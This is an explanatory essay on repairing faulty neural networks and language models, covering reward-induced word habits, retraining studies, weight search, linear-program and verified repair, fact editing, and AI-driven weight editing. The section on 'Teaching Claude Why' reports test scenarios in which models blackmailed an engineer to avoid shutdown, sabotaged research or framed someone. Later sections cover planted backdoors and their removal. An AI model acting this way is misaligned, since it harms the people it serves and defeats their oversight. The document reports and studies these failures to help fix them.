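Language models have far too many weights and training examples for most of these methods. Their developers usually repair them with further training, either on examples of good replies (supervised fine-tuning) or with reinforcement learning, which gives higher rewards to better replies. Rewards can also cause failures, as OpenAI found when it investigated why its models mentioned goblins so often.

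After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and the use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced only 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

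The personality's prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs with these words.

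OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The probable explanation is a loop in which the reward made creature words more common, OpenAI used some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training reinforced the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found other overused words, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

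This kind of attribution takes less computation than influence functions because it tests a few rewards instead of millions of examples. It worked partly because the failure was a word whose uses a computer can count. A subtler habit, such as slightly too much flattery, would be much harder to trace this way.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data. It had already started training GPT-5.5 by then, so Codex needed the instruction in its prompt. The filtering required some judgement because most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

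The evidence for the cause is strong but not conclusive. OpenAI does not report training the same model with and without the reward, which would test the cause directly. It also does not report how often goblins appear in a model trained after the repair.

### Training on the test and training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is a better-controlled study prompted by a more serious failure. In Anthropic's fictional scenarios, models working on their own with tools such as email faced an ethical dilemma, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers looked for training that would stop this.

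The researchers first looked for the cause of the failure. They concluded that safety training for the Claude 4 models had left a gap, because nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chats without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behave as AIs in such stories often do. One piece of evidence is that in one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI had a name other than Claude.

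The researchers then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured its average rate of misbehaviour in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The amount of training text is measured in tokens.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
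| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, misbehaviour fell by only 7 points, which is surprising because the examples closely resembled the test and the AI behaved well in all of them. To get better examples, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the prompt when they generated the replies, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules. They removed the instructions before training. The new replies discussed the ethical problem instead of merely ignoring the temptation, and the results were much better.

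In the last row, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user asks for help in a situation where breaking a rule would achieve a reasonable goal, and the AI gives thoughtful advice in line with Anthropic's constitution. Training on these examples produced the same result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In the full procedure, a model rewrote each reply to match the constitution more closely, and leaving out that step raised misbehaviour from about 1 percent to 19 percent.

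#### What the separate audits found

A low rate on the test could mean that the model had learned to behave well in general, or only in scenarios like the test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore used a separate automated audit that covered many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall result, even though its training examples were much less like the test.

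Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial dilemmas, the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on the dilemmas. Training of this kind can also make matters worse by depriving developers of a test that used to reveal the problem. Deleting the gorilla label deprived outsiders of such a test.

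Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action. The test results support this well, since adding reasons to similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour from 15 to 3 percent. The audit results are harder to interpret, because the larger set of dilemmas apparently contained reasons too, yet its effect did not carry over. The variety of the advice, or how much it differed from the test, may have mattered as much as the reasons.

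They also tried training on documents instead of conversations. Some discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AIs behaving admirably, none of which involved blackmail. In a separate experiment, training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats also helped slightly, although the model didn't need the tools.

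### How far the training carries over

Other evidence is less encouraging. Anthropic's interpretability team states in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic published this seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues. The two are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues selected their best results from many attempts and Lindsey describes what often happens. But a developer planning a repair should expect results closer to Lindsey's description until a separate test shows otherwise.

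OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports results that contrast directly with those of Kutasov and colleagues. A model trained on documents about AIs that behave badly behaved worse in situations similar to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason step by step. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad behaviour. The later training may explain the disagreement, because Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with reinforcement learning that targeted harmful behaviour, which could have preserved the effect. The models and documents also differed, so neither result is conclusive.

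Using several different tests during the repair seems to help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to train small language models out of ten failures, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each failure, an agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

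(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. This measure has the same form as the improvement rate for training programs, with a perfect score in place of the developer's fix. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean over the benchmarks. If a method scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0 on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.53 but the geometric mean is 0, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above 0. The evaluation also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

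For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced misbehaviour in almost all audits with Petri. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. This agrees with what Kutasov and colleagues found when they trained on dilemmas like the ones in their test.

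The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the comparison somewhat favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The main experiments used models with at most about 7 billion weights and failures that already had good benchmarks. A developer who faces a new failure has to build benchmarks for it first, and keep at least one of them out of the repair.

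## Computing a direct edit to the weights

In retraining, the training procedure determines which weights change. A developer can instead pick a few weights and compute new values for them, much as a programmer might change one character of the fare function. Researchers hope that such an edit can be as local as a changed line of code.

*Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) argues that retraining is poorly suited to fixing a single urgent failure. Retraining optimizes overall accuracy, so it may improve accuracy without fixing the failure, or fix the failure and introduce others. If a car mistakes stop signs for speed limit signs, its developers may want to fix that error even if the car gets slightly worse at reading parking signs. The paper treats direct edits as a temporary patch until developers can retrain the model properly.

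Most methods first locate the weights to change and then compute the new values. They differ mainly in how they compute those values, which may be by trial and error, by solving constraints, or with a formula.

### Searching for new values

Sohn, Kang and Yoo's tool, Arachne, uses trial and error. The revised paper, *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, first posted in 2019), measures each weight in two ways. The gradient loss is how fast the error changes when the weight changes. The forward impact is how much the weight contributes to the output. For a weight w_ij that connects neuron i to neuron j in the next layer, it is

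(o_i w_ij / Σ_l o_l w_lj) × ∂O/∂o_j,

where o_i is the average output of neuron i and O is the output of the network. The fraction is the share of neuron j's input that arrives through this weight, and the derivative is the effect of neuron j on the final result.

A weight can matter to the failing inputs simply because it matters to every input. Arachne therefore computes both measures twice and combines them:

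score = (value on failing inputs) / (1 + value on passing inputs).

Suppose one weight has a gradient loss of 0.8 on the failing inputs and 0.6 on the passing ones, and another has 0.6 and 0. Their scores are 0.8/1.6 = 0.5 and 0.6/1 = 0.6, so the second weight ranks higher even though its gradient loss on the failing inputs is smaller. Arachne keeps every weight that no other weight beats on both measures. In three small image classifiers, this left only 8 to 14 weights on average.

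Differential evolution then searches for new values. It keeps 100 candidate patches, each a list of values for the chosen weights. To challenge one candidate, it picks three others at random and computes

v = a + F(b − c),

with F between 0.5 and 1. The challenger takes most of its values from v and replaces the old candidate if it is at least as good. For the second weight of the two-weight classifier, candidates of −0.5, −0.6 and −0.8 with F = 0.5 give −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.4. That value repairs (1, 3) but breaks (1, 3.5), so it would lose to an existing candidate of −0.62, which gets both right.

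To compare candidates, Arachne gives each input 1 point if the patched model gets it right and 1/(1 + loss) if not, and adds up

fitness = (points on passing inputs) + α × (points on failing inputs).

The constant α sets how much damage a repair may do. The default is 10, so fixing one failure can outweigh breaking the model's behavior on several inputs it previously got right.

#### What the search achieves

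Arachne works best when the failures are all of one kind. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the most common error was labeling a cat as a dog. Sohn and colleagues used half of the test images to make the repair and the other half to check it. The patch reduced this error by 83 percent on the first half and 71 percent on the second, so most of the improvement carried over to new images.

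However, with the same setting of α, accuracy on cats rose by 40 percentage points and accuracy on dogs fell by 37. The patch had mostly moved the boundary between the two classes, as changing one weight does in the two-weight classifier. The two changes nearly cancel in the overall accuracy, so that figure alone would make the repair look harmless. Setting α to 1 prevented most of the loss on dogs, but also most of the gain on cats.

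Mixed failures are even harder to repair. When the researchers picked a tenth of all the CIFAR-10 errors at random, Arachne fixed 11 percent of them. It also broke some previously correct inputs. The paper's text gives this figure as 0.3 percent, but its table and counts imply about 3.1 percent, or about 225 newly broken images against about 200 fixed ones.

Across 15 combinations of model and error type, Arachne removed 61 percent of the targeted errors on new images, while Apricot, which moves the weights towards those of successful submodels, removed 10 percent and took tens of times longer. The comparison somewhat favours Arachne, because Apricot is designed to improve overall accuracy, and because Sohn and colleagues cut Apricot's additional training from 20 passes through the data to five to save time.

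#### Better localisation

Later methods keep this design but change how they choose the weights. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to the transformer, the type of network behind current language models and many image classifiers. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, which multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. RepTran chooses weights only from these blocks. It multiplies Arachne's scores for each weight by a score for the neuron attached to that weight. The neuron's score is high if its activity is strong on failing inputs and varies differently on failing and passing inputs.

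Across 18 groups of failures in a vision transformer, RepTran's repair rate, the share of previously wrong test inputs that the repaired model gets right, averaged 74.7 percent. Arachne's averaged 17.1 percent. The individual rates are rough because some groups had only eight or nine failing test images, but the difference in the averages is large. Localisation that works on a small classifier evidently needs adapting for a different kind of network.

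*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) proposed choosing neurons by their Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint result fairly among the players. Suppose a wrong class gets a score of 0 without neurons A and B, 2 with A alone, 4 with B alone and 10 with both. A adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 4. B adds 4 or 8, so its value is 6. The exact calculation takes far too long for a large network, so the paper's tool, SHARPEN, uses an approximation that needs one backward pass.

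SHARPEN ranks the layers first and then the neurons within the worst layers. Its search algorithm, CMA-ES, learns which weights should change together, whereas differential evolution does not track this explicitly. Sun and colleagues report that SHARPEN beat the best earlier methods by up to 10.6 percent at removing backdoors and 11.8 percent at reducing unfairness, usually with an accuracy loss below 2 percent. But in their main example, SHARPEN finds a backdoor by comparing the faulty model with a clean one, and a team that has a clean model for the same task could probably use that model instead of repairing the faulty one.

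### Turning a repair into a linear program

A search can end without a repair, and nobody then knows whether one existed. Constraint solving avoids this. In the two-weight classifier, the weights are 2 and −1 and the input (1, 3) wrongly gets a negative score. Let the new weights be w1 and w2. We can require (1, 3) to score at least 0.1 and (1, 3.5) to score at most −0.1, and ask for the smallest total change:

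minimise |w1 − 2| + |w2 + 1|

subject to w1 + 3w2 ≥ 0.1 and w1 + 3.5w2 ≤ −0.1.

The inputs are known numbers and only the weights are unknown, so both conditions are linear. The absolute values are easy to rewrite as linear conditions too. This makes the repair a linear program, a type of problem for which standard solvers either find the best answer or prove that there is none.

We can solve this example by hand. The score of (1, 3) has to rise by 1.1, from −1 to 0.1. Adding 1 to the first weight raises the score by 1, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 3. The repair with the smallest total change therefore leaves the first weight at 2 and adds 1.1/3 to the second, bringing it to about −0.633. The input (1, 3.5) then scores about −0.22, so the other condition also holds.

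The guarantee covers only the inputs on the list. The edit also raises the score of (1, 3.1) from −1.1 to about 0.04, which flips its output to positive. If the correct output is negative, the repair has created a new failure next to the one it fixed.

Even for the listed inputs, the guarantee adds little, since anyone can check them by running the repaired model. The solver's advantages are that it finds the smallest change and can determine when no repair exists. If we required (1, 1) and (1, 3) to be positive and (1, 2.5) to be negative, it would report that no pair of weights works. Differential evolution would continue to search until it ran out of generations.

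#### Networks with more than one layer

The calculation is harder in a deeper network because changing an early layer can switch later neurons on or off. Many networks use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so each neuron is either on or off for a given input. The full set of these states is the activation pattern. The output is a linear function of the weights in any one layer as long as the activation pattern stays the same.

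Suppose a neuron multiplies an input of 2 by a weight of 1, applies ReLU, and passes the result on through a weight of 3. The output is 6. If we change the first weight by δ, the output is

3 × max(0, 2 + 2δ),

which equals 6 + 6δ until δ reaches −1 and stays at 0 for anything lower. A linear program cannot represent that bend.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, removed the bend by using two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and determines only the activation pattern, meaning which neurons are on. The second computes the values with the edited weights but uses the first copy's activation pattern. In the example, the neuron now stays on whatever δ is, so the output is always 6 + 6δ. Repairing one layer therefore becomes a linear program, however deep the network is.

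This method works on only one layer at a time. If the second weight also changes, by ε, the output is (3 + ε)(2 + 2δ), which is no longer linear because it contains the product of two unknowns. The repaired model also isn't an ordinary network, because it needs both copies to run. APRNN, a 2023 successor, keeps the ordinary structure. PRoViT, which Ishimoto and colleagues compare with RepTran, repairs only the last layer of a vision transformer. No neurons come after that layer, so the switching problem does not arise, and the linear program stays small.

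### Guarantees over whole regions

Nobody can list every photograph of a stop sign, so a more useful guarantee would cover a whole region of inputs. In the two-weight classifier, we could require a score of at most −0.1 for every input with x1 = 1 and x2 between 3.2 and 4. The score is linear in x2, so checking the two ends of this range covers the infinitely many inputs between them. If (1, 3) must still score at least 0.1, the smallest repair raises the first weight from 2 to 3.1 and leaves the second at −1. The total change is 1.1, three times as large as before.

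In a ReLU network, the output is a linear function of the input only where the activation pattern stays the same. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method therefore cuts the region into pieces with a constant pattern and adds a condition for every corner of every piece. APRNN instead makes the pattern constant over the whole region, but it still has to list the region's corners. A box in 16 dimensions has 2^16 = 65,536 corners, and repairing a network over one such box took APRNN over 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory. A box that lets every pixel vary in a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit would have 2^784 corners.

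Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, avoid listing corners. (This is a different group from the one behind DeepGauge.) Their tool, ProRepair, divides the network into early layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and a few last layers, which turn the features into a class. The linear-program methods usually change the last layers. ProRepair changes the early ones:

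1. Compute the features of a failing input.
2. Look for a small box of feature values nearby for which the last layers provably give the right class.
3. Adjust the early layers by gradient descent until the features of the failing input fall inside the box.

The proof in step 2 comes from a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs over a whole box of inputs. To repair a region, ProRepair finds the input in it that seems to violate the requirement most, repairs the network for that input, and runs the verifier on the whole region. If the verifier cannot confirm the repair, ProRepair splits the region in two along the dimension that appears to matter most and repeats the process.

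#### How well ProRepair works

The experiments covered 76 models and six benchmarks. The largest were ResNet-18 and VGG networks, image classifiers with millions of weights. Ma and colleagues planted backdoors in them and gave each method 50 images on which the hidden trigger caused a wrong output. The table shows results for a VGG-11 network that reads traffic signs, with a trigger that blends a faint pattern into the image. SEAM and I-REPAIR offer no guarantee and also received some clean training data.

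| Method | Listed failures fixed | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on other images with the trigger | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 97.6% | 1.2% | – |
| ProRepair | 100% | 96.7% | 88.8% | 1.5 s |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur's method | 100% | 8.4% | 10.6% | 6,018 s |
| APRNN | 100% | 5.4% | 11.8% | 342 s |
| SEAM | 90% | 80.5% | 55.5% | 0.8 s |
| I-REPAIR | 6% | 96.6% | 1.9% | 2.1 s |

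Both linear-program methods corrected all 50 images, as guaranteed, but ruined the classifier's accuracy, which is one of their worst results. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a small white square as the trigger, they preserved accuracy slightly better than ProRepair did, but their repairs worked on only 30 to 37 percent of new images, compared with 90 percent for ProRepair. Over all 24 combinations in the main backdoor experiment, ProRepair lost about 2 points of accuracy on average and got about 73 percent of new triggered images right.

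The experiments also included REASSURE, which comes closest to the perfectly local edit originally hoped for. It attaches a small patch network for each failing input. On a digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, REASSURE kept accuracy on ordinary digits at 96.3 percent. But it raised accuracy on other blurred, rotated or otherwise corrupted digits only from 75.3 to 75.4 percent, while ProRepair raised it to 88.1 percent. Ma and colleagues compare REASSURE to a look-up table. An exception for a single age is the right repair for the fare function, but an exception for a single photograph in an image classifier leaves the next photograph misclassified.

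ProRepair's best-known region test uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its networks has five inputs and only 300 hidden neurons. One safety property requires the network to advise that there is no conflict when an intruding aircraft is far away and much slower. ProRepair repaired all 36 networks that violated the property, in 1 to 21 seconds each, and APRNN repaired eight. These repairs guarantee the property throughout the region it covers, including for inputs that nobody listed. However, the data for these networks is not public, so Ma and colleagues could not measure whether the repaired networks still give good advice outside that region.

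Regions around images are harder to repair. On CIFAR-10, ProRepair repaired 50 of 50 regions in which 20 pixel values could vary, and 41 of 50 in which 160 could. On handwritten digits, it repaired 49 of 50 regions in which all 784 pixels could vary by only 0.001. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, neighbouring shades in an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart, so each of these regions contains only one image that such a file could store.

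The verifier limits what can be repaired. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with a cruder one, the number of successful repairs with 160 varying values fell from 41 to 0. The experiments cover only models far smaller than a language model, and there is little reason to expect current verifiers to handle much larger ones.

### Writing a fact into a language model

Language models often fail by stating a wrong or outdated fact. For example, a model trained before 2024 will say that Margrethe is the monarch of Denmark, although Frederik succeeded her in January 2024. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presented ROME, a method that uses a formula to correct such facts.

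ROME treats the second matrix of a feed-forward block, W, as a kind of memory. The block turns the word "Denmark" into a list of activations called the key, k. W then turns the key into an output called the value, Wk, which later layers use to produce the answer. To locate the fact, ROME scrambles the subject of the sentence, then restores the model's internal states one at a time to see which brings back the right answer. Meng and colleagues found the strongest effects in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject.

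The edit needs a key k* for the subject and a value v* that makes the model answer "Frederik", which ROME finds by gradient descent. The new matrix W′ must turn k* into v* while changing the outputs for ordinary keys as little as possible:

minimise the average of |(W′ − W)k|² over ordinary keys k, subject to W′k* = v*.

Let D = W′ − W be the change, r = v* − Wk* the gap to close, and C the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys. The average to minimise is then the trace of DCDᵀ. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the best D satisfies DC = uk*ᵀ for some vector u, so D = uk*ᵀC⁻¹. The condition Dk* = r then gives u = r / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), and the edit is

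W′ = W + r (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The change is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix.

The two-weight classifier is a small example of W with a single output. With W = (2, −1), k* = (1, 3) and a target of 0.1, r is 1.1. If ordinary inputs are equally spread in both directions, C is the identity matrix, and the change is 1.1 × (1, 3)/10 = (0.11, 0.33). The new weights are 2.11 and −0.67, and (1, 3) scores 0.1 as required. If ordinary inputs instead have much larger values of x2, so that C has 1 and 9 on its diagonal, the change becomes (0.55, 0.18). The first weight now changes more than the second, because changing the second would disturb the ordinary inputs more.

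ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, from 2022 and partly by the same researchers, puts many keys into a matrix K and the corresponding gaps into a matrix R, and computes

D = R Kᵀ (C0 + K Kᵀ)⁻¹,

where C0 is C multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect the existing contents. For one fact this is almost ROME's edit, but slightly smaller, because MEMIT balances the new facts against the old instead of forcing an exact match. It also spreads the work over several neighbouring layers. With five layers, the first closes a fifth of the gap, the second a quarter of what remains, and so on until the last one closes the rest. MEMIT wrote thousands of facts into models of up to 20 billion weights.

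The formula guarantees the edited matrix's output for only one key. Separate tests are needed to check whether the model answers reworded questions correctly and whether its answers about related facts have changed.

#### Does it help to locate the fact first?

ROME locates a fact before editing it, much as a programmer has to find a faulty line before changing it. However, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the layer where tracing located a fact was a poor guide to the layer where an edit worked. The researchers traced facts in a language model, then edited each fact at different layers and compared the results. The choice of layer to edit predicted success well, and adding the tracing results barely improved the prediction.

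Tracing shows which states carry the information when the model answers, but an edit can succeed anywhere it can change the answer, including before or after those states. In the fare function, the place found by tracing is also the place to edit, because only one comparison produces the wrong fare. In a network with many layers, each of which adds something to the output, the two places may differ.

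### Repairing models that write code

Models that write code have a similar problem with outdated knowledge. When a software library removes a parameter from a function, a model trained earlier keeps using that parameter, so its code fails. In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repair such failures with a tool called ASTRA. This is harder than changing one fact because the answer is a whole program, and each repair had to correct, on average, between 85 and 293 token positions.

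In one example, a new release has removed the parameter `loop` from a function. The correct code closes the bracket, but the model prefers a comma, ready to add the parameter. ASTRA measures how much each neuron in the feed-forward blocks contributes to the difference between the right token and the wrong one. It adds up

|k_t (c_t · w) / s_t|

over all failing tokens t. Here k_t is how active the neuron is, w is the vector it adds to the model's internal state, c_t is the direction that favours the right token over the wrong one, and s_t is a scaling factor. ASTRA then changes w for the neurons with the highest totals, less than 1 percent of all feed-forward neurons on average.

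ASTRA computes all the corrections together because they interfere with each other. Suppose two tokens each need their lead over the wrong token to grow by 3. A correction of size 1 for either token raises its own lead by 1 but lowers the other's by 0.5. Correcting the first token by 3 leaves the second 4.5 short, and correcting the second by 4.5 then lowers the first token's lead by 2.25. Solving for both corrections at once gives 6 for each, and both leads grow by 3. When Gu and colleagues made ASTRA correct the tokens one at a time, the share of repaired programs that passed their tests fell by 34 percentage points.

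They tested three models with about 1, 8 and 9 billion weights on 622 Python tasks and 708 Rust tasks. AlphaEdit builds on ROME and MEMIT. STAR is an earlier method for repairing selected neurons, and low-rank adaptation trains a small set of extra weights.

| Method | Programs that pass their tests | Time per repair |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 20.1% | – |
| Low-rank adaptation | 35.8% | 1.3 s |
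| AlphaEdit | 38.7% | 5.4 s |
| STAR | 48.4% | 5.8 s |
| ASTRA | 66.7% | 2.7 s |

ASTRA had the highest score for every model and language, though its lead for the largest model on the Python tasks was too small to be significant. Its side effects on unrelated code were small in the two larger models and more noticeable in the smallest.

The results are weaker evidence about maintaining a model than they seem. For each repair, ASTRA receives a reworded version of the test task and a correct solution to it. A model could therefore pass by reproducing that solution, and the tests don't show whether it would use the new function properly in a different program. Gu and colleagues also restored the original weights before every repair, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would behave after several hundred repairs in a row, although a real library update would require many repairs at once.

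The paper also supports Hase and colleagues' finding at the level of single neurons. Gu and colleagues calculated a patch that could change every neuron in a layer, then compared the neurons that contributed most to the patch with those that contributed most to the failure. The two sets shared only 15 to 20 percent of their combined members, although two random sets would share about 2 percent. Changing the neurons that ASTRA located still worked, because changes to many different sets of neurons can produce the same repair. Localisation is useful here mainly for finding neurons that need only a small change.

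The choice of layers differs too. AlphaEdit changed layers 4 to 8, while ASTRA never chose a layer in the first 58 percent of any model. This doesn't prove that late layers are better in general, because ASTRA's score favours neurons near the end. It counts only a neuron's direct contribution to the output, not its effects through later layers.

### Comparing the methods

All these methods need access to the weights, so users of a model that runs only on its developer's servers cannot apply them. None needs the full training set. The table lists the largest model tested with each kind of method.

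| Kind of method | What it needs besides the weights | What it guarantees | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search (Arachne, RepTran, SHARPEN) | Failing and passing examples with labels | Nothing | Vision transformer, about 86 million weights |
| Linear program (Sotoudeh and Thakur, APRNN, PRoViT) | Inputs or small regions with required outputs | Every listed requirement holds, or the solver finds no solution | The same vision transformer, last layer only |
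| Verified repair (ProRepair) | Inputs or regions, and a verifier | Every listed requirement holds, if the repair succeeds | ResNet-18 and VGG-16; much smaller networks for regions |
| Formula for facts (ROME, MEMIT) | A prompt, the new answer and a sample of ordinary text | ROME: the chosen key gives the chosen value. MEMIT: nothing exact | 20 billion weights |
| Formula for code (ASTRA) | A task description, a correct solution and some ordinary prompts | Nothing | 9 billion weights |

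The strongest guarantees are available only for the smallest models. A developer of a small control network, such as those in ACAS Xu, can state a property in terms of distance and speed and use a verifier to confirm that it holds for every input in the range. For a language model, nobody can yet describe "all questions about the Danish monarch" as a set of numeric ranges, so a verifier would have no defined set of inputs to check.

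For an ordinary image classifier that confuses two classes, search is probably the easiest method to apply, because it needs only labelled examples and works with any type of neuron. The developer should set α low at first and check the accuracy of both classes, since a repair that fixes one class by mislabelling the other is no better than the original fault. ProRepair is worth trying when the failures share a visible cause, such as fog or a planted trigger, because its repairs carried over well to new images in those cases.

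## Letting a language model choose the weight edit

Arachne, ProRepair and ROME each apply a method that people designed in advance. In weight-space programming, a language model works out the edit for each case. It inspects another network's weights and changes them without gradient training, much as a coding agent edits source code. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) introduced the term on November 2, and at least half a dozen follow-up papers appeared that month.

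The language model that makes the changes is the editor, and the network under repair is the target. The procedure usually goes like this:

1. The editor runs the target on practice problems and reads the failures.
2. It analyses the target's weights and activations, usually with Python code, and forms a hypothesis about which part causes the failures.
3. It computes a change to that part and writes it into the weights.
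4. It runs the changed target on practice problems, ideally alongside the original and a control such as a random change.
5. It keeps, adjusts or discards the change, and continues until it has used up its budget.
6. The researchers test the final weights on problems that the editor never saw.

The budget is often 50 forward passes, but each pass processes a whole batch. In one follow-up study, a single pass could include 512 complete answers.

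### A small model that reasoned in circles

Qwen3.5-0.8B is an open language model with about 0.8 billion weights. In thinking mode, it writes out its reasoning before answering, but it often repeats the same few lines until it reaches the length limit. Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make Qwen better at mathematics. Astra changed 131,072 of Qwen's weights, about 0.016 percent of the total.

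| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (simpler word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers cut off at 32,768 tokens | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the edit step by step. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran them through Qwen and recorded the model's internal state, a list of 1,024 numbers that every layer adds to. Subtracting the average state on the productive texts from the average on the looping texts, and scaling the result to length 1, gave a direction u that the state moves in when the model loops.

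Astra then edited the second matrix of the feed-forward block in two layers. The output of this matrix is a weighted sum of its columns, so a column that points partly along u pushes the model towards looping whenever it is active. Astra replaced each chosen column w with

w − α(u · w)u.

For example, suppose u is (1, 0) and a column is (2, 5). With α = 1, the column becomes (0, 5) and no longer pushes towards looping. With α = 6, it becomes (−10, 5) and pushes away from looping five times as strongly as it originally pushed towards it.

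Astra chose the columns and α by trial and error. Editing every column in the two layers with α = 1 raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9 to 33 percent, and α = 3 raised it to 48 percent. A random direction gave 12.5 percent, so the direction mattered. The final edit used α = 6 on 64 columns in each layer and scored 55 percent.

The result is unusually easy to check. Takehi and colleagues released complete logs, and an engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt the edited model from them (Maier, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming*). But each budget had only one run, and more passes did not always help. With 25 passes instead of 50, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1 percent.

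Astra also had some help with the diagnosis. According to Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem, though not how to fix it. Astra repaired some much smaller networks just by looking at their weights, but Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that the Qwen repair relied on Python programs and on running the model.

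### Simpler ways to stop the loops

A user could also have switched thinking mode off, which is Qwen's default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent rerun in which the unedited model, with thinking mode off, scored 44 to 52 percent on MATH-500 under the same length limit. The edit therefore brought thinking mode up to roughly the level the model already reached without it. The edit repaired thinking mode, but that doesn't mean Qwen became six times better at mathematics.

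Barry tried to replace most of Astra's search with a linear program, the kind of problem that some provable repair methods solve. Astra found u in 15 minutes but spent about eight hours deciding how much to change each column. Let h_t be the activations that the columns multiply at token t, and let v_j be the amount of u to add to column j. The edit then adds (v · h_t)u to the model's state, and the smallest suitable v solves

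minimise Σ |v_j|

subject to v · h_t ≤ −δ for looping tokens and |v · h_t| ≤ ε for productive tokens.

The first condition requires v to push the model away from looping by at least δ, and the second requires it to leave productive reasoning almost unchanged. In practice, no v satisfied every condition, so Barry let the program violate some of them for a penalty. A solver then took about a minute.

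| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% |
| Linear program with Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% |
| Linear program with a direction from a repetition detector | 16,271 | 47.8% |

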